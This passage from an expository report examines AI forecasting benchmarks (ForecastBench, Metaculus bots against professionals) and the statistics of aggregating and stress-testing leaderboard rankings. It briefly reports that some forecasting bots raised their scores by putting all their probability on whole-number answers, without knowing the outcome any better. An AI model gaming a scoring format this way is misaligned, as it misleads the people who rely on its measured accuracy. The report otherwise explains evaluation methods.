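Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. With 527 entries, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, unless many other entries also have small p-values. Neither entry's p-value was close to that threshold.

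Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for these two still deserve attention, because other people had named them before the analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the point of comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi AI, because the institute had singled out its system because it ranked first on largely the same market questions.

A forecaster who submitted the price shown with each question would have had an index of 70.9 on market questions in August. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher than that, and Cassi AI's system scored 5.7 points higher. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the copied price.

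ForecastBench also ran its own simple models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. The median index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Even with the price, the models did worse than if they had copied it.

This supports Good Judgment's suspicion about simple models, but the human forecasters were also given the market price with all 90 of their market questions, and some forecasters cited it in their reasoning. A fair comparison would measure how much each group improved on the price.

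*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) found that frontier models added almost no information beyond the market price across 25 ForecastBench rounds, and that the amount didn't increase with scale. In the one published human round, the superforecasters added at least ten times as much. A specialised system such as Cassi AI's may do better than the frontier models tested, and a single round is weak evidence for the human figure.

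### Why the superforecasters' index fell

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August only because ForecastBench adds an average difficulty back to each score, and that average had risen.

For August, the calculation is:

Adjusted Brier score = −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596

Brier Index = (1 − √0.0596) × 100 = 75.6

In April the average difficulty was about 0.0561, so the adjusted score was 0.0388 and the index 80.3.

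The drift also hid progress by AI. The best AI index on market questions rose only from 75.8 in April to 76.6 in August, as if AI had barely moved. Using April's average difficulty for both dates gives a different picture:

| Market questions, at April's difficulty | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Best AI system | 75.8 | 81.5 |

The AI lead in August therefore comes from a newer system that did better relative to the market, not from the changing scale. But the lead is only 0.0047 Brier points, and both intervals in the comparison with the market are more than 0.03 wide.

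Gaps between index values also change when the difficulty of the questions changes. The superforecasters' lead over a forecaster who submitted the due-date price shrank from 4.0 to 3.3 index points between April and August, even though their lead in Brier score stayed the same. Dominus recommends quoting the score relative to the market, which doesn't drift.

### Metaculus: people and bots on the same questions

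Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions in the same season. Its FutureEval tournaments combine the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. The head-to-head score for a question is 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it), so a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave the eventual outcome 80%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and −1.25 means 79%.

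| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In July 2026, Good Judgment wrote that Metaculus professionals had led by a large margin in every competition, which matched the results published by then. Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reported the spring result on 2 September.

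The spring tournament used 99 shared questions: 63 yes/no, 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice. Metaculus chose the bot team by performance on a separate set of questions, so bots couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. The professionals had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

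This design addresses several of Good Judgment's objections, since the human forecasts were fresh and the professionals could work together. Its main limitation is that every question resolved within months, so it doesn't test long-term forecasting. It also counts only the forecasts standing when a question closed, so it doesn't test updating over months.

The change from −20.0 to −1.25 is too large to be luck, since the two intervals imply a standard error of about 5 points for the difference. Each season has different questions, which could explain part of the change, but the professionals answered the same new questions as the bots.

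In the spring, the conclusion still depended on how Metaculus combined the results. The professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions, and a share that high would occur less than 1% of the time if each question were a fair coin toss. But the bots' wins were often larger, so the average difference in scores was not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.247).

The professionals also did better as individuals than as a team. When Metaculus ranked all entrants by total score, nine of the ten professionals placed above every bot. The bot Preseen-Chestnut, which answered only 71 questions, came 15th by total score but would have been fifth among the 20 listed by average score. Pooling bots also helped. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals' team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

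The bots did worse on yes/no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but better on numeric ones (+3.47), though Metaculus warns that the samples are small. Part of the numeric advantage could come from the software. When the answer had to be a whole number, some bots had learned to put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without any better knowledge of the outcome. People draw their forecasts on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them.

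In the summer tournament, the professionals' lead fell to 0.26 points. The published p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to 6, so we can't tell from this result whether the bots had improved since the spring. Individually, however, the professionals had lost ground. According to Wilson, only four ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine.

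### How the claim spread

Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he now thinks they are close. He has also been working with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

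If the Cup follows Metaculus' usual tournament rule, it adds up time-averaged scores, which favour bots because bots can update their forecasts constantly. FutureEval scores each forecast once, so it is the better test of judgment.

By November most of the qualifications were gone. Citing the institute's July post and the Metaculus Cup, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional forecasting questions. In the July post, the institute had said only that parity was likely and that its results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

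### Which differences are real

The two ForecastBench leaderboards disagreed in April mostly because they used different questions and waited different lengths of time before listing new systems. One left out market questions, where the superforecasters had their widest lead, and listed systems 40 days sooner than the tournament leaderboard. The disagreement narrowed as newer systems reached that leaderboard.

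The scoring method affected how the results looked more than it affected who was ahead. The Brier Index moved the projected parity date by two months and made the superforecasters seem to decline, but it couldn't reorder the entries. At Metaculus, however, the gap was small enough that counting wins and averaging scores supported different conclusions.

The effect of the old human baseline is still unknown. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 design to have the same faults. If the new round included both forecasters who worked alone and a group that could discuss and update its forecasts, it could show how much of the AI systems' parity depends on how the humans worked.

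Some of the change is clearly real progress by AI. In about a year, the bots at Metaculus closed most of a 20-point gap with professionals who answered the same questions. On ForecastBench, the best AI system went from slightly worse than the market price in April to better than it in August, although that lead is not secure after correction for the number of entries. The best AI systems are therefore probably now about as accurate as strong groups of human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Neither benchmark has yet shown this for questions that take years to resolve.

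## Combining many tasks into one ranking

Two of the common aggregation rules, counting wins and averaging scores, supported different conclusions about the professionals and the bots at Metaculus. Some rules combine the scores themselves. Others rank the systems on each task and combine the rankings, which discards the size of the gaps between scores.

### Rules that combine scores

The arithmetic mean is the most common rule. For a system with scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ on *n* tasks:

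Arithmetic mean = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*

This assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on any other. That is plausible if every score is a percentage of correct answers on tests of similar difficulty, but not if the tasks use different units. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with the following invented scores, where lower is better.

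| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| System B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| System C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

System A has the best mean (2.79, against 3.27 for B and 3.37 for C), mainly because it wins task 3, where the numbers are largest. C is best on three of the six tasks but has the worst mean. If task 3 measured an error in dollars, reporting it in thousands of dollars would reverse the ranking to C, B, A.

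A common remedy is to divide each score by the score of a baseline system on the same task, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ:

Baseline-normalised mean = (*x*₁/*b*₁ + *x*₂/*b*₂ + … + *x*ₙ/*b*ₙ) / *n*

The units cancel, but the choice of baseline can decide which system ranks first. Philip Fleming and John Wallace warned about this in a 1986 paper on summarising computer performance tests. Suppose system A makes errors of 10 and 40 on two tasks, and system B makes errors of 20 on both.

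| Baseline | A's ratios | A's mean | B's ratios | B's mean | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 0.5 | 1.25 | A |
| B | 0.5 and 2 | 1.25 | 1 and 1 | 1 | B |

Averaging error ratios across tasks can make the ranking depend on the baseline. Suppose system A has errors of 10 and 40 on two tasks, and system B has errors of 20 and 20. Each system wins when it is the baseline, because doubling one error and halving the other should cancel out, but the ratios 2 and 0.5 average 1.25. Using a third system as a neutral baseline doesn't help. If its errors are 10 and 10, B wins by 2 to 2.5, and if they are 5 and 40, A wins by 1.5 to 2.25.

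The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

Geometric mean = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

With the geometric mean, A and B tie at 1 whichever of them is the baseline, because √(2 × 0.5) = 1. They also tie without a baseline, at √(10 × 40) = √(20 × 20) = 20. Changing the baseline multiplies every system's geometric mean by the same factor, so the order can't change.

The benchmark *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to 100 forecasting tasks on numerical series such as electricity demand and shop sales. Its baseline, seasonal naive, repeats the last season's values, so next Monday's forecast might be last Monday's figure. A model's skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of its error ratios. The best model, Chronos-2, scored 47.3%, so its error was typically 47.3% below the baseline's.

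The geometric mean gives equal weight to equal percentage changes. Cutting an error from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting one from 20 to 10, so scores near zero can have a very large effect on the result. In the table by Colombo and colleagues, C's perfect score of 0 on task 1 makes its geometric mean 0, so it would win no matter how badly it did on the other tasks. Shchur and colleagues limit this effect by raising ratios below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering ratios above 100 to 100.

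The median is the middle score once a system's scores are in order. Like the arithmetic mean, it requires comparable scores, but extreme results barely affect it. Its drawback is that it doesn't reflect how low the worst scores are. If a system scores 80% on three tasks and 10% on two, its median is 80%, and it beats a system that scores 79% on all five, even though their arithmetic means are 52% and 79%.

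### Rules that combine ranks

Ranks avoid the problem of units, because first place is first place whether the task measures dollars or degrees. The simplest rule averages a system's places:

Mean rank = (place on task 1 + place on task 2 + … + place on task *n*) / *n*

The win rate is the share of comparisons with rivals that a system wins, averaged over the tasks, with a tie counting as half a win. It may look like a different rule, but Shchur and colleagues prove that it always gives the same order. If a system comes third of five on a task, it has beaten two of its four rivals, so its win rate there is 50%. In general, with *M* systems:

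Win rate = 1 − (mean rank − 1) / (*M* − 1)

Pairwise ratings give each system a number *R* and use the differences to predict who will win. The Elo ratings of chess players work like this, and the statistical version is the Bradley–Terry model:

Chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A rating method gives each system a single number for its strength, choosing the numbers that best fit the observed wins and losses. Shchur and colleagues prove that when every system has run every task, these ratings give the same order as the win rate. Ratings are more useful when systems have faced different rivals, because a win over a strong opponent then counts for more than a win over a weak one. Because each system has only one rating, the method doesn't fit well when one system beats another on code but loses to it on translation.

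All these rank-based rules assume that each place is worth the same on every task. Their results also depend on which other systems are entered. Suppose A beats B on three of five tasks. A third system, C, then enters and finishes between B and A on the two tasks that B won, and last on the other three. A's average rank worsens from 1.4 to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B moves ahead of A.

| | A's places | A's mean rank | B's places | B's mean rank |
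|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C arrives | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| After C arrives | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.8 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1.6 |

Adding C moves B ahead of A, although nobody reran either system. C finishes between B and A on the two tasks B wins, so each of those wins now puts B two places ahead of A, while each of A's three wins still puts it one place ahead of B. A's win rate stays at 60%, but B's rises from 40% to 70%. A's Elo lead of about 70 points becomes a deficit of about 53. The fitted ratings now imply that B would beat A 58% of the time, but B beat A on only 40% of the tasks.

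Pairwise majority puts system A above system B if A wins on more tasks than B, so adding another system doesn't change their order. However, it doesn't always produce a ranking. If three tasks give the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B on two tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

### Arrow's theorem

These faults are not accidents of particular rules. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that applies to benchmarks if each task counts as a voter and each system as a candidate. It concerns rules that use only the order on each task. With three or more systems, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

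- It produces a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the orders on the tasks.
- If every task puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- No single task decides the whole ranking by itself.

Mean rank, win rate and Elo break the third condition, as the example with newcomer C showed. Pairwise majority breaks the first. A leaderboard that copied the order on one task would satisfy the first three conditions but break the fourth.

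One way around the theorem is to use the scores themselves instead of each task's ranking. With an arithmetic or geometric mean, system A's average depends only on A's results (and a fixed baseline, if there is one), so adding another system can't change the order of A and B. But the organisers then have to defend an assumption that rankings don't require, such as that a 5% improvement is worth the same on every task.

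The other way is to stop requiring the rule to work for every possible set of orders. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) takes this approach, noting that natural limits on the orders can make sensible aggregation possible again. A classic example from voting theory arranges the candidates along a line, which here could run from the smallest system to the largest. If each task has an ideal size and ranks systems lower the further they are from it, pairwise majority can't produce a cycle when the number of tasks is odd and there are no ties.

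*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) found that, on two language-model benchmarks, one model beat each of the others on a majority of tasks, so no cycle affected first place. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) found no such winner on SuperGLUE, a set of English-language comprehension tasks.

### Rescoring the language leaderboards

Before chatbots became common, researchers compared language models mainly on GLUE, its harder successor SuperGLUE, and XTREME, which covers 40 languages. All three averaged scores across tasks, even though the tasks used different measures, such as accuracy and correlation. GLUE and SuperGLUE also included human scores, which several models had passed by 2021.

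Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, recalculated benchmark rankings with the geometric mean and the harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/score. Both give low scores more weight than the arithmetic mean does. The human baseline rose from 16th to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE, while the XTREME ranking did not change. Shavrina and Malykh concluded that models had not reached human level on SuperGLUE.

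Their SuperGLUE result comes from a change in the tasks, not the change of mean. The published arithmetic mean covers eight tasks, but their other means also include two diagnostic tests on which people did much better than the models. The table compares people with DeBERTa, the leading model, on the same tasks.

| SuperGLUE | People | DeBERTa | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, 8 tasks | 89.8 | 90.3 | DeBERTa |
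| Geometric mean, 8 tasks | 89.1 | 89.9 | DeBERTa |
| Arithmetic mean, 10 tasks | 89.4 | 88.3 | People |
| Geometric mean, 10 tasks | 88.7 | 87.6 | People |

DeBERTa leads on eight tasks and people lead on ten, whichever mean is used. A similar difference may explain why Rofin and colleagues found the same top seven systems on GLUE with the arithmetic and geometric means.

Colombo and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean with the Borda count, a voting method that adds up each system's ranks across tasks and so gives the same order as mean rank. The winner was the same under both methods on GLUE (105 systems), SuperGLUE (24) and XTREME (15). Kendall's tau between the full rankings was 0.92, 0.91 and 0.82, meaning that roughly 96%, 96% and 91% of system pairs were in the same order. The differences could still matter to developers, since the third-place system on XTREME fell to sixth under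 the Borda count.

Rofin and colleagues found more disagreement when they tried eight voting rules. On GLUE, people rose from 15th to second under two of them, the plurality rule and the Dowdall rule. The plurality rule counts first places, while the Dowdall rule gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. On SuperGLUE, people came first under both. Here, using ranks did change how people compared with machines, because people were the best on several tasks and clearly worse on a few others.

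Rofin and colleagues found a tau of only 0.41 between the Borda count and the arithmetic mean on GLUE, while Colombo and colleagues found 0.92. One likely reason is that Rofin and colleagues ranked 30 systems and Colombo and colleagues ranked 105. A long list contains many pairs of very unequal systems, which any sensible rule will order the same way.

Rofin and colleagues also tested how much each rule's ranking depends on which systems are included. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often an addition changed the order of the systems already there. They repeated this 50 times. On GLUE, the order changed an average of 9.1 times per run under the Dowdall rule, 8.0 under the Borda count and 2.8 under the Copeland rule, which scores a system by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. The order never changed under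 the arithmetic or geometric mean.

A strong system can stay first under different aggregation rules while the systems below it change places considerably. *From Variability to Stability* (Shevchenko, Zholobov and colleagues, 2024) ranked 11 recommendation algorithms, which suggest films or products to users, on 30 datasets with eight rules. EASE came first under all eight. SLIM came second under Minimax, which ranks systems by their heaviest defeat against any one rival, but fourth by mean rank, sixth by arithmetic mean, ninth by geometric mean and tenth by harmonic mean, where it fell below a baseline that recommends the most popular items to everyone. SLIM probably scored close to zero on a few datasets, which hardly affects a mean rank but can sharply lower a geometric or harmonic mean.

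Shevchenko and colleagues also tested how stable each rule's ranking was with less data. They drew 100 pairs of random five-dataset groups and measured the rank correlation between the two rankings in each pair. The correlation averaged 0.83 for the geometric mean and for mean rank, 0.72 for the arithmetic mean and 0.53 for Minimax. Colombo and colleagues similarly found that Borda rankings changed less than arithmetic-mean rankings when they removed tasks.

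### Replaying four time-series leaderboards

The newcomer C came from an invented example, and Rofin and colleagues added systems in a random order in their tests. In November 2026, Sikder and Pillutla checked how often real submissions make existing systems swap places (*What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*). They replayed the histories of four leaderboards for models that forecast numerical series, skipping any update that changed the test data. At each update, they counted the pairs of top-ten systems that swapped places even though neither system's results had changed.

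| Leaderboard | Pool-dependent rule | Updates replayed | Updates with a swap | Pairs swapped | Pairs swapped under a geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | Mean rank | 141 | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| TIME | Mean rank | 44 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | Mean rank | 11 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| fev-bench | Win rate | 30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 226 | 31 | 43 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the formula, since a geometric mean uses only a system's own scores and the baseline's. The 43 swaps are an empirical finding, but the total slightly overstates how often readers would have seen one. TIME sorts its table by a geometric mean, so its 13 swaps happened in a column of ranks that doesn't set the displayed order. Excluding TIME, there were 30 swaps in 19 of 182 updates, about one update in ten.

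On 7 September 2026, three new systems from unrelated organisations joined GIFT-Eval, which reversed the order of limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent. Those three had mean ranks of 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85 without the new systems, and 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15 with them. On fev-bench, the addition of timeh2o-v1-tiny in October swapped second and third place.

The systems that swap places were almost level, with gaps far too small for the leaderboards' data to detect reliably. Readers lose nothing by treating them as tied. But developers cite exact places in papers and announcements, and a place that depends on which other systems were submitted that week doesn't justify that precision.

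A developer could also manipulate a ranking by changing which systems are included in the comparison. When Sikder and Pillutla added a near-copy of one GIFT-Eval entry, with every error multiplied by 1.000001, the order of the top ten changed in 42 of 128 cases. Removing one system from outside the top ten changed that order in 28 of 121 cases.

A weakness of the geometric mean is that a single dataset can account for most of the uncertainty in a comparison between two systems. Sikder and Pillutla measured each dataset's contribution on GIFT-Eval, which has 28 datasets. Under the geometric mean, one dataset accounted for more than half of the uncertainty in 28 of the 45 pairs among the top ten systems, most often a dataset on solar power. Under mean rank this happened in only three pairs, because the number of systems limits how much one dataset can change a system's average rank. Sikder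 and Pillutla recommend that leaderboards using the geometric mean publish the largest share of uncertainty that any one source contributes to each comparison.

The two rules also disagree about which systems are good. One system was 43rd on GIFT-Eval by mean rank and seventh by geometric mean.

### How many tasks a developer has to target

Developers can also raise a system's rank by training it on the benchmark's own data. Gordienko and colleagues calculated the fewest tasks a developer would have to include in training to bring each model to first place. They covered 22 models on MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows this number for the median model.

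| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The win rate was the hardest to manipulate on both. Suppose a model scores 50% on every task and beats half the field, while the leader averages 75% and beats 95% of the field. If training on a task gives the model a perfect score there, cheating on half the tasks closes the 25-point gap in the arithmetic mean. Closing the 45-point gap in win rate takes cheating on about nine tasks in ten, because each one raises the model's win rate on that task by only 50 points.

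These figures depend on assumptions that favour the developer. Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never harms performance elsewhere. Training on leaked data may help much less than that.

Stronger models are also a greater concern than the median model, because few companies would try to push a mediocre model to first place. The win rate has a smaller advantage when measured by the share of models that could reach first place by training on at most five tasks. On MMLU, this share was 14% under the arithmetic mean and 5% under the win rate, but the uncertainty intervals are wide because there were only 22 models. On BIG-Bench Hard, it was 0.98% under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under the win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

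No ranking rule is completely safe from manipulation. Gordienko and colleagues cite a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that with three or more candidates every reasonable voting rule can be manipulated in some situation. Ranking by win rate makes it harder to gain from training on a few tasks, but a system's win rate can change when other people submit systems.

### The case for scores and the case for ranks

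The main argument for averaging scores is that the size of a difference matters to users. On fev-bench, the statistical method AutoETS had a win rate of 33.0%, well above the seasonal naive baseline's 19.6%. But its skill score was −26.8%, meaning its error was on average about 27% higher than the baseline's. AutoETS probably beat the baseline on most tasks and did much worse on a few. Those few would matter to someone who has to rely on one method for every task, but a ranking by wins doesn't show how large the losses were.

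Ranks also exaggerate tiny differences. If ten systems score between 90.0% and 90.9%, a system can move from last place to first by gaining one percentage point, while a system far behind the group could gain 20 points without moving up a place. HELM, a set of language-model evaluations from Stanford, originally used the win rate because its tasks used different measures. According to Gordienko and colleagues, a 2025 version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score, partly because small variations in scores affected the win rate too much and partly because the win rate depended on which models were compared.

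The argument for ranks is strongest when there is no known way to convert one score into another. Rofin and colleagues compared seven language models on accuracy, computational efficiency (such as energy use and running time), and social bias. Nobody knows how many points of accuracy a kilowatt-hour is worth, but ranking the models on each criterion is easy. DeBERTa, the most accurate model, did not come first in any of the rankings that combined all three criteria, because it needed far more computing power than the others.

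Ranking still involves value judgments because the organisers have to choose weights. Rofin and colleagues gave accuracy a weight of 0.4 and the other two criteria 0.3 each, and different weights could have produced a different winner. They found that 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE could each beat or tie every rival in pairwise comparisons under some set of task weights. Google's T5, for example, does so if two tasks get half the weight each and the rest get none.

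Giving every test configuration equal weight is also a choice. GIFT-Eval averages over 97 configurations, and four of its 28 datasets supply eight each, so those four make up a third of the average. But the ranking on fev-bench barely changed when Shchur and colleagues gave every subject area the same total weight.

The geometric mean of ratios to a baseline is a good choice when every task measures error on a positive scale and no single dataset dominates the mean. The arithmetic mean is easier to explain when every task reports the same kind of percentage and the tests are similarly difficult. Ranks are better when the units can't be compared, and calculating each system's win rate against a fixed list of reference systems prevents newcomers from reordering the others.

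Some benchmark designers don't publish an overall ranking. Shavrina and Malykh give the example of KILT, a benchmark of language tasks that require factual knowledge, which reports a separate result for each task and no total. This suits a reader who needs a system for one task, because an average over ten others is mostly irrelevant to them. But people still want to know which system is best overall, and if the organisers don't calculate a total, developers and journalists can calculate their own with whatever rule they like.

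## Testing whether a ranking holds up

A published order can change when somebody scores the same results differently, and it can change when the systems face new tasks. These are separate weaknesses, so a full check needs several steps:

1. List the defensible alternatives for each scoring choice.
2. Recompute the order under each alternative.
3. Measure how well the orders agree.
4. Put an interval on the gap between each pair of systems, treating items from one source as a cluster.
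5. Compute the smallest detectable gap.
6. Group the systems into tiers.
7. Correct the winner's score for the luck that helped it win.

Steps 1 to 3 are a sensitivity analysis of the scoring choices. Steps 4 to 7 test whether the benchmark has enough data to support the ranking.

### Rescoring the same results

An alternative scoring choice is defensible if a competent organiser could have chosen it to answer the same question before seeing the results. Replacing the Brier score with log loss usually qualifies, but choosing a period to start on one system's best day does not, because the organiser would have to see the results first.

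Changing one choice at a time first helps show which choices affect the ranking. But two changes that each preserve the ranking can reverse a close pair when combined. Suppose system A leads system B by 0.010. Removing duplicate questions cuts the lead by 0.006, and so does removing questions with unclear outcomes. A stays ahead after either change alone, but B leads by 0.002 after both.

One way to test a ranking is to vary the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) ran 100 simulations that built test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, and in the proportions of each of two existing evaluations. Individual models changed rank and some pairs reversed order, even when the overall order stayed much the same.

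A harsher version removes the tasks that help the leader most. *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared up to 20 top models on each of ten leaderboards and applied three checks to every pair. The higher-scoring model had to win more than 60% of the tasks, lead by more than a fifth of the task-to-task variation in the gap, and stay ahead after losing the fifth of the tasks that favoured it most. The higher-scoring model failed at least one check in more than half of the pairs.

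On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models. The failure rate hardly changed whether Oh used 7 subjects or all 57. This is expected because the checks measure how consistent a lead is, and adding tasks of the same kind doesn't make it more consistent. A model with a small but real lead would fail the checks however large the benchmark was.

Testing some alternatives requires new runs, because the published scores don't show how the organisers or developers ran each system. For example, models that forecast numerical series take a stretch of past values as input, but none of the six time-series leaderboards that Sikder and Pillutla examined records how long that stretch was. They ran four open models on 70 of GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations, once with the history length in the leaderboard's reference notebook and once with only the last 512 values.

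| Model | Change in error with 512 values | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | +15.3% | +4.1% to +32.6% |
| Toto | +15.3% | +4.0% to +27.1% |
| Moirai-2.0 | +6.2% | +1.6% to +10.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | +2.7% | −0.9% to +6.2% |

For comparison, the errors of the ten highest-placed systems on the same configurations differed by at most 11.8%. One unrecorded setting may therefore matter as much as the difference between first and tenth place, although the intervals are too wide to confirm that it matters more. Another unrecorded setting had a smaller effect, with Toto's error on a 12-configuration subset 5.5% higher than its published result when it returned a single forecast instead of the median of 256 samples.

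### Kendall's tau and its limit

Kendall's tau counts the pairs of systems that two orders rank the same way and the pairs that they rank in opposite ways:

Tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / number of pairs

Kendall's tau is −1 when one ranking completely reverses the other. Five systems make ten pairs. If two neighbours swap places, the rankings agree on nine pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

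Suppose a leaderboard ranks five systems A, B, C, D, E, and the organisers try three alternatives.

| Alternative | New order | Tau | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss instead of the Brier score | B, A, C, D, E | 0.8 | B |
| Spot score instead of time-averaged score | A, B, C, E, D | 0.8 | A |
| Second half of the period only | A, C, B, D, E | 0.8 | A |

Kendall's tau is the same whether the top two systems swap places or the bottom two do, but most readers care far more about the top two. Two rankings can therefore have a tau of 0.8, which some researchers treat as the threshold for strong agreement, and still disagree about which system is best.

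The problem gets worse with more systems. If the winner among 20 systems drops to last place and the other 19 keep their order, only 19 of the 190 pairs change, and tau is again 0.8. Organisers should therefore report, next to tau, how often each system came first and how far the published winner fell in the worst case. Calculating tau on only the top ten systems also helps, because it leaves out the easy pairs that raise tau on a long list.

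### FinTrace: an order that survived

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 13 language models 247 financial data tools and 800 questions of the kind finance professionals ask. It scores each one on nine metrics, such as whether the model chose the right tools, avoided repeated calls and reached a correct answer. The overall score is the plain average of the nine.

Dropping each of the nine metrics in turn and averaging the other eight tests whether the ranking depends on any single metric. Five of the drops left the order of the 13 models unchanged. Each of the other four swapped exactly one of the 78 pairs of models, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.974. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 remained the top three throughout. Giving the groups of metrics equal weight, or replacing the average with the median, swapped only the models in eighth and ninth place.

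The published scores show why first place is so stable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all nine metrics, so no set of weights could put Sonnet ahead. Some weights could put GPT-5.4 ahead, because it scored higher on the factual correctness of the final answer (3.00 against 2.65 out of 5). A user who cares only about correct answers would choose GPT-5.4, but dropping one metric at a time cannot reveal this because the remaining metrics together always outweigh factual correctness.

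The test also doesn't check anything that all the versions share. Six of the nine metrics are grades from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the 13 models ranked and came second. When Cao and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge instead, tau was 0.949, and the only change near the top was that GPT-5.4 overtook Claude Sonnet 4.6 for second place. The two models were almost level under both judges, so this is weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had favoured itself. Cao and colleagues found no sign that the new judge favoured DeepSeek's own entry.

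Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which finished first, third and fourth, also wrote the draft reference solutions that human experts then reviewed. Any advantage they got from resembling the reference solutions would remain after most of the metric drops, because several metrics use those solutions. Every version of the ranking used the same 800 questions, so the high tau doesn't measure how much the ranking would change with 800 new ones.

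### Intervals for the gap between two systems

To estimate how a ranking would fare on new questions, statisticians treat the existing ones as a sample. If two systems answered the same questions, the best method is to subtract one score from the other on each question and work with the differences:

Standard error of the gap = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of questions)

An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the gap between two systems' average scores has roughly 95% confidence. If it includes zero, the data don't show which system is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends computing the standard error from the difference between the two systems' scores on each question. Questions that are hard for one language model tend to be hard for others too, and subtracting the scores removes this shared difficulty. If the two systems'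 scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the gap.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or take several tasks from one dataset, and those belong together as a cluster. For clusters of equal size *k* in which the differences have a correlation of *ρ*, applying the effective sample size formula within each cluster gives:

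Clustered standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a reading test has 20 passages with ten questions each, system A leads by 8 percentage points, and the differences have a standard deviation of 50 points.

Ordinary standard error = 50 / √200 = 3.5, so the interval is about 1 to 15

Clustered standard error with *ρ* = 0.3 = 3.5 × √3.7 = 6.8, so the interval is about −6 to 22

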